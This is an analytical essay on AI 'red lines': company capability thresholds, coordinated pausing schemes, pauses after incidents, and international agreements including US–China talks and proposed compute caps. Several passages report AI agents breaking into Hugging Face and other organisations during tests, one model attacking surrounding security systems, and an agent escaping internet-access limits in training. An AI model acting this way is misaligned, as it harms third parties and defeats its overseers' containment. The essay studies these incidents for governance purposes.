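The policies' provisions on rivals tend to loosen the rules. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another company crosses a threshold without them. Like Google's allowance for rivals' models, these clauses make sense for a single release. But they can let a company do less after a rival crosses a threshold, which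 is when coordination would require more of it. OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on its clause about rivals.

### How soon others catch up

A company's restraint protects people only until someone else offers the same capability without similar restraint. Among the leading companies, this can take only a few months. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed AISI's simulated network attack in the first half of 2026.

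Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem, because their developers can't restrict access after release. The Qwen model that hacked its way across four computers in 2026 was downloadable. The leading models had rarely managed this a year earlier, so downloadable models can acquire some dangerous skills within about a year of the leading ones. The attack doesn't show that they are close to Astra, because it targeted machines with known kinds of weakness, which is far easier than finding new flaws in a hardened browser.

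The speed of progress also affects how far a pause sets a company back. If the length of software task a model can complete doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated, a company that was level with a rival falls about 8 percent behind if it pauses for two weeks, and by a factor of seven if it pauses for a year. A company can therefore pause briefly to improve safeguards without losing much ground, even if its rivals continue. A red line might require it to stop for years, and few companies would do that without some assurance that their rivals would stop too.

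### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a way to give them that assurance. If tests revealed a sufficiently dangerous capability in one company's model, other developers would pause too.

The scheme has five steps. First, an evaluator tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers are then notified and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that caused the pause.

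Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can hold developers to the plan.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | A single company that refuses may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The developers together | It may violate competition law, and a company could pay the penalty and carry on |
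| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | Companies may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | Governments have to pass and enforce it |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor best balanced what would work against what companies might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, and it could notify rivals without the companies dealing with each other directly. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that leading laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That wording does not specify a danger threshold, and Alaga and Schuett left it for others to define.

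In August 2026, OpenAI partly followed something like the voluntary version. It tested Astra, announced its concern the day after forming it, paused some of the work, improved its safeguards and resumed when it was satisfied. It did not stop all training of Astra, which the second step would have required. Other developers got the notice that the third step requires, but none is known to have paused in response.

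A binding version would make it easier for a company to admit a danger. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason to delay the tests or interpret the results generously. If its admission made every company pause, it would not fall behind. However, a company that was already behind might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up.

False alarms would also do more harm. If ten developers each tested four models a year, and each test had a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a danger, there would be a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm stopping the whole industry that year. "Cannot rule out" would be a particularly poor trigger because it is meant to include models that are probably harmless.

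One solution is to treat "cannot rule out" as a warning and require a pause only after a confirmed crossing. In Astra's case, this would have given rivals 25 days to prepare. When OpenAI confirmed the crossing, it already considered its safeguards adequate, so a general halt would have made little sense. A better rule might have let each rival continue with similar models once an auditor had approved equivalent safeguards. The auditor would still need to decide which models are similar, which Alaga and Schuett leave open.

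Mengesha makes a less demanding proposal, in which developers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in various scenarios and what would prompt them. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing. With this registry, OpenAI could have known before August which of its rivals would respond to news of a Critical model. Mengesha cites the threshold experiments as support, saying that cooperation collapses when players are uncertain about either the location or the consequences of a threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, only uncertainty about the location had that effect. The case for the registry still holds, because it rests mainly on players' doubts about what others will do.

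### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI stopped a wider range of work after this incident than after the finding about Astra. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused using its advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let the runs resume one by one as it secured them.

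OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the pause specifically to the incident. The two causes are hard to separate, but OpenAI restricted work on only one model after the finding about Astra. Following the incident, it restricted a type of activity across several models because it had discovered weaknesses in the environment where it trained and tested them.

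The incident also exposed a gap in the thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any other model Critical, so the harm came from a model below the level at which the framework calls for special safeguards during all development. OpenAI later gave models the hardest tasks from the same test and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when instructed to develop attacks and run without its usual protections. Astra, the more capable model, never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings. Even so, danger evidently depends on how a model behaves and where it runs as well as on its capabilities, and a capability threshold doesn't cover behavior or setting.

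Incidents are useful triggers because they leave less room for dispute. It takes no statistical analysis to establish that an agent broke into another company, and the victim can report it even if the developer would rather not. But the harm has already happened by then. Learning this way was tolerable for a break-in that OpenAI could contain, but it would be useless for an AI that nobody could bring back under control.

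Developers can also pause repeatedly after incidents while keeping control of their own thresholds. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations during tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Each company paused because of its own incidents and decided for itself when to resume.

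OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computation it monitors, and reported that these measures were very expensive and delayed its research. Companies will evidently accept substantial expense and delays to prevent a repeat of something that has already happened to them.

### Learning, or moving the line

Both companies have also changed their thresholds and the promises attached to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed the release of high-risk models, and even critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar.

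The first of those changes was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 policy also allowed OpenAI to sell a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI mainly changed how it decides whether they do. In 2023, it planned to run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place and require a score of medium or lower. Since 2025, its leaders have judged whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. They can consider protections that such a test would miss, such as limiting access to trusted customers, but outsiders have less to check their decision against.

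OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside scrutiny. Its 2023 policy said independent third parties would audit the test results and the safeguards. The 2025 policy provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI presented the revision as a simplification that left two clear thresholds, each with specific commitments. That is a fair description of the changes to the thresholds, but it doesn't explain why audits had to become optional.

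In its 2025 policy, OpenAI expected to revise the policy again before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have been Critical, the company was still promising that revision, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 wording. The delay at least avoided suspicion that OpenAI had changed the threshold to suit Astra, but it also meant that the company was working out which safeguards a Critical model should have while the model that needed them was waiting for release.

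There is a good case that companies revise their policies because they learn. Nobody in 2023 could have known exactly which protections a model like Astra would need. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored only the training runs it considered most dangerous, and the incident showed that this was too narrow. Anthropic likewise had to correct the wording of CB-2, which many models already met. Refusing to correct such mistakes would mean keeping a bad rule for the sake of consistency.

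The less charitable reading is that companies change a threshold when it starts to constrain them. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May, and in September it found that Opus 5.5 was below the new version. It also dropped its pledge to pause as competition intensified. OpenAI had not yet needed an exception for rivals' releases when it added one, but its models began reaching the High level soon afterward.

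Each reading fits a different part of the record. Companies have mostly made the safeguards they require of themselves stricter, as one would expect if they were learning from tests and incidents. But they have weakened their promises to stop regardless of what rivals do, as one would expect if they feared losing ground by stopping alone. The weaker promises matter more for von Wendt's proposal, because rivals who know a company's current threshold still can't rely on it if the company may change it when a model gets close.

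Companies could avoid this problem and still revise thresholds as they learn more if they applied any relaxation only to models whose training begins after they announce it. They could still tighten thresholds immediately. Under this rule, Anthropic's correction of CB-2 would have had to wait for the next model, or for an outside auditor to agree that the old wording was a mistake.

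## What governments have agreed about red lines

A treaty could stop companies from moving their own thresholds, but governments would first have to agree on where to set them. Governments have agreed on numerical limits for two environmental dangers, with very different results. Politicians chose the number in both cases, and they would probably have to do the same for AI.

### The 2°C target and the ozone treaty

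In Copenhagen in 2009, governments recognised that global warming should stay below 2°C, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep it well below that level. Everyone at the negotiations knew the limit and knew that the others did too. But each country decided for itself how much to cut its emissions, and the cuts they pledged were never enough to meet the target. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if countries kept all their pledges.

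The 2°C target gave countries little reason to do more. Scientists expect 2.1°C of warming to be worse than 2°C, but they know of no sudden jump in harm between the two, so no government has a special reason to fear the last tenth of a degree. The target also limits the warming from everyone's combined emissions, so nobody can accuse a single country of exceeding it. A red line for AI could avoid this second problem, because each developer either has or hasn't built a forbidden model. The first problem would remain if the danger from AI rises gradually.

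Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement easily. The United States withdrew, rejoined, and four years later gave notice that it would leave again (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. Its members agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. The size of the cut was a compromise between negotiators, and nobody had shown that the remaining half was safe. The treaty also restricted members' trade with countries that stayed out, both in these chemicals and in some products containing them.

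To use invented numbers, suppose a country saves 4 by continuing to use the chemicals and loses 1 in trade for each country that has joined the treaty. It does better outside the treaty when only two countries have joined, but it does better inside once five have. With enough members, the trade restrictions turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, whatever limit the negotiators chose.

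The treaty also had the advantage that substitutes turned out to be affordable, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out as the evidence of damage grew.

A number chosen by politicians needs a penalty for crossing it, as does a red line drawn well short of the danger. The climate negotiators did not attach a penalty to their target, and it remained an aspiration. Because the ozone negotiators included one, they could start with a rough number and tighten it later.

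Scientists from China and the West proposed a similar penalty for AI in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their AI rules meet a common standard. This would put pressure on a country that wants to sell AI abroad, but it would do much less to restrain a government that wants a dangerous system for its own army, or a company that keeps its best model for internal research.

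Governments could also withhold advanced chips from countries outside an agreement, since only a few countries can make them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China in order to stay ahead. Because these restrictions apply whether or not China accepts a red line, they give it no reason to accept one. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the September 2026 talks. Such an offer may also be becoming less valuable to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

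### What the agreements contain

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that red lines for AI already exist and are gaining support. The main agreements and appeals since 2024 contain some, but they rarely specify where the lines are or what happens to someone who crosses them.

| Agreement or appeal | Who made it | Line | If someone crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Scientists from China and the West | Five things that no AI should do or be able to do | Nothing yet; the scientists wanted countries to lose market access |
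| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 AI companies at first | Each company's own thresholds for intolerable risk | The company gives up the model if it can't reduce the risk |
| Lima meeting, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | People, not AI, control the use of nuclear weapons | No stated consequence |
| Global Call, September 2025 | More than 300 public figures and 90 organisations | None specified; asks governments to agree on some | Asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms" |
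| US–China summit, 25 September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | None; a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Does not apply |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | None reported; internal controls and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | People take part in military decisions that use AI | No stated consequence |

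The IDAIS scientists went furthest in naming red lines. They said no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. Nor should any AI substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". They also said no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. This last line is a sensible addition because the others depend on tests that such deception could undermine.

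Most of these lines are vague because they depend on words such as "serious", "substantially" and "unduly". The scientists knew this and wanted researchers to turn the lines into tests before there was a meaningful risk of any model crossing them. It is probably too late to do that for cyberattacks, since a model with Astra's hacking skills could presumably cause serious financial losses. No penalty followed, because no government had adopted the line.

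At a summit in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting, companies made commitments with a clearer consequence. They promised to define the level at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This has the form of a red line, but each company sets the level and judges its own safeguards. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, said they would work towards shared thresholds.

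The White House accord is newer but contains less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still be useful, but if each company keeps its own thresholds, an auditor can only check whether the company followed its own rules.

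### What 76 experts could define

The Athens Roundtable, which The Future Society held in London in December 2025, shows how difficult it is to move from naming a general danger to defining a red line. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies, discussed which AI risks should never be permitted. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the red lines they discussed had notable support but not full consensus.

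Some of their proposals are easier to apply than the IDAIS lines because they concern what a developer does to a model. One would ban models that, while in use, keep updating their own weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour). Another would deny advanced models direct access to the computers they run on and to large financial or cloud services. An inspector can check compliance with either without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. The second would be expensive, though, because companies already sell AI agents that do useful work on rented cloud computers.

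The experts proposed thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development. Crossing one would automatically trigger tighter restrictions or a halt, but the thresholds were "yet to be defined". Participants pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI and that the process is continuous, so any limit would look arbitrary and be contentious technically and politically.

They were also pessimistic about new treaties. For biological and chemical weapons, several preferred to rely on existing conventions and ask international courts to apply them to AI. This would save years of negotiation, and most countries already accept the underlying ban. But developers have to decide how much help a general-purpose model may give a student of biology, and a ban on making biological weapons does not settle that.

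### The dispute over the Global Call

The Global Call has much more public support than any of the proposals from London. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and enforced. The appeal lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but no red line for any of them. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give ten examples of red lines on the campaign's website but say they do not focus on endorsing specific ones.

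Critics argue that most of these examples are general aims for regulation. To them, a red line is a recognisable point at which governments take drastic action, whereas people already use AI for "human impersonation" and "mass surveillance". They note that a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs would resemble the other examples, even though many signatories would probably oppose it. They expect conflict when signatories discover that they wanted different things.

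This is a serious objection if the purpose is coordination. The Call made it common knowledge that many prominent people want red lines, but not which ones.

The organisers reply that the Call was a first step and that the next is to find the best lines. They accept that there are gray areas, but argue that these are a reason to set a threshold together. They think the number can be arbitrary as long as there is a limit, just as a nuclear regulator might have chosen a limit ten times stricter or looser. A treaty could state the prohibitions in general terms, and a technical body could write the tests and update them as science advances. The organisers also think the publicity was worthwhile even if no treaty follows.

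The organisers are right that an arbitrary limit can work, as the Montreal Protocol shows, but it worked there because the treaty penalised countries that stayed out. Their reply is less convincing on common knowledge, because people who support a limit that someone else will set later have agreed only to a process and may reject the result. The campaign's website also cites company policies as red lines already in operation, including OpenAI's conditional promise to halt development of Critical models, but that promise did not work as a red line in Astra's case. The organisers do say that companies' definitions need strengthening and harmonising.

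The Call's deadline is also less demanding than it sounds. The organisers' timetable requires only that, by the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly begin work on a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries issue a joint statement launching treaty negotiations. After either step, governments would still have to negotiate the agreement that the Call demands.

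The organisers report holding six workshops and talking with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They say the same six areas of danger came up at every workshop, which suggests some agreement on what to worry about. By early December 2026, however, there was no public sign of an international agreement on red lines, or of either step in the timetable. The last opportunity on The Future Society's list for the year was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but the host, the United States, was unlikely to help. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes Trump as telling Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it.

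### Washington and Beijing

Because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, an agreement between those two countries would matter more than a declaration by many others. On 25 September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and neither contains a red line. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

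The two governments also did not specify when to use the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted three days later that they had not given a starting date, listed the incidents that would justify using it, or described what each would tell the other. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* still predicted that they would settle the details in the coming days. Neither government is known to have published conditions for using the channel since.

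In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposed that the US and China notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

These triggers would have led to different results in 2026. Triolo's would have required the United States to tell China that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Chan's might not have, because nobody reported harm on the scale of a closed hospital. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. Triolo's trigger would not have covered that breach, because it happened in a third country. Triolo added that both governments would first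 have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise they might not know about an incident they were supposed to share.

The governments had planned another exchange by November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint, Bessent said beforehand that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up the channel. Afterwards he reported progress on only one of these aims, saying that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

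This is hard to treat as a firm commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways, saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. The first version might forbid an automatic defence against incoming missiles, while the second would allow an AI to keep choosing targets once a general had ordered the operation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator and did not say what the guardrails were.

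In about two months, the dialogue produced one spoken principle about military AI, which only the American side has described in any detail, and a communication channel with no known conditions for its use. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought even the limited September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Why agreeing in advance is hard

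The first obstacle is the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. If both countries advanced at the same pace and agreed on a red line that the leader would reach in 12 months, American companies would stop there and Chinese companies would catch up seven months later. The United States therefore has a reason to reject a common line. Freezing AI at each country's current level would instead preserve the American lead for as long as the agreement lasted, which gives China a reason to reject a freeze.

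Naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when they agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to limit the size and guns of battleships that nobody had yet built. The treaty also allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The limits held for over a decade, which would be a long time in AI, but many Japanese officers resented the unequal ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

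The American government sees its lead in AI as protection. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, a red line that let China catch up would be dangerous. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models, citing the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

The two leaders also describe the danger differently. Xi said in Washington that people must ensure AI is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. But it is hard to infer from speeches what either would give up. A leader whose country is behind loses little by calling for restraint, and Trump's opposition to regulation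 could reflect the American lead as much as his view of the risk.

Governments may accept the same limit for different reasons. Finke lists loss of control, military instability, engineered pandemics and unemployment as possible motives for limiting AI. A government worried about unemployment and one worried about human extinction can sign the same text, but they will disagree about when it is safe to lift the limit.

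Each side also fears that a red line will bind it but not the other. The Future Society's experts expected governments and companies to claim exemptions for national security, arguing that beating a rival is in everyone's interest. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long such suspicions can last. It has 189 members and no expiry date, but no inspectors. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it, Russia accuses the United States, and Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, acknowledged a past violation. A government deciding whether to accept a red line for AI would want better verification than the convention provides.

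Governments still have a good reason not to wait for proof of danger. Before anyone has built the systems that a red line would forbid, neither country can be sure which of them would gain by crossing it, and no company's business depends on doing so. This makes restraint easier, although the danger is also less obvious then. If governments wait, they may have to negotiate after one country has already gained an advantage from the technology they want to forbid.

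### Narrow lines and shared warnings

One answer is to begin with red lines that countries give up almost nothing by respecting. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is the best example. No president wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, whatever a rival does with its own computers, so each country has its own reason to comply. The agreement therefore needs little enforcement, but it is also weak evidence that the two countries could agree to give up something they want.

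The Shenzhen principle goes further, so it is harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A commander who has to wait for human approval may lose that advantage. Compliance is also hard to check. The experts in London noted that an outsider can rarely tell whether an officer has considered an AI's recommendation or merely approved it. An agreement could instead require a minimum review time or limit how many decisions one officer may approve in an hour, but each government would have to let the other see its military records.

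Another answer is to agree on warning signs before red lines. If the incident channel had a clear trigger, a government that reached it would only have to inform the other. This is much less demanding than halting development, and each honest report would give the other government some evidence that its rival keeps agreements. The Future Society adds that incidents can show which red lines are increasingly at risk of being crossed and reveal harms that nobody thought to forbid.

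However, a government that reports an incident admits that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal how the system works. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information. They could limit each report to what happened, which systems it affected and whether it has stopped. The governments would also need warning signs from tests, which can appear before any harm occurs. Bessent's plan to share good practice in testing could help, but nobody has announced any result.

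### When a limit should end

Governments may accept a strict limit more readily if they know how they can get out of it. Finke examined this for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO would cap training compute. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed specifies conditions under which the parties would consider the danger over and end the agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and the United States did with a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

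Finke compared several possible conditions for raising the cap. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risk has fallen, and verifiable if every member can see whether it has been met.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Protection of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
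| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements, but they illustrate a problem that also affects red lines. The condition closest to the danger is harder to verify than a calendar date. Some of the other conditions can be manipulated. A country that wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents, and a company that expected the cap to expire could spend the waiting period preparing to develop AI rapidly once it ended.

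Finke's solution borrows from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to research the ozone layer, and they agreed to binding cuts two years later in Montreal. Finke reverses this order because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did. The cap would apply immediately for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long.

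This plan reduces the fear that a limit will bind only one side, and it allows governments to act before they agree on what safety requires. But a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models every year even if nobody raised it. If training efficiency tripled annually, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after five years a developer at the cap could match a model that would have needed 243 times (3⁵) as much compute at the start. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods. Even so, to keep models below a fixed level of capability, governments would have to lower the cap regularly, but Finke's plan is mainly about when to raise it.

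The plan also favours whichever member worries least about AI. The cap ends after five years unless members agree to extend it, even if they disagree about whether it is safe to continue. A government that wanted to resume the race could therefore wait for the deadline and refuse every proposal.
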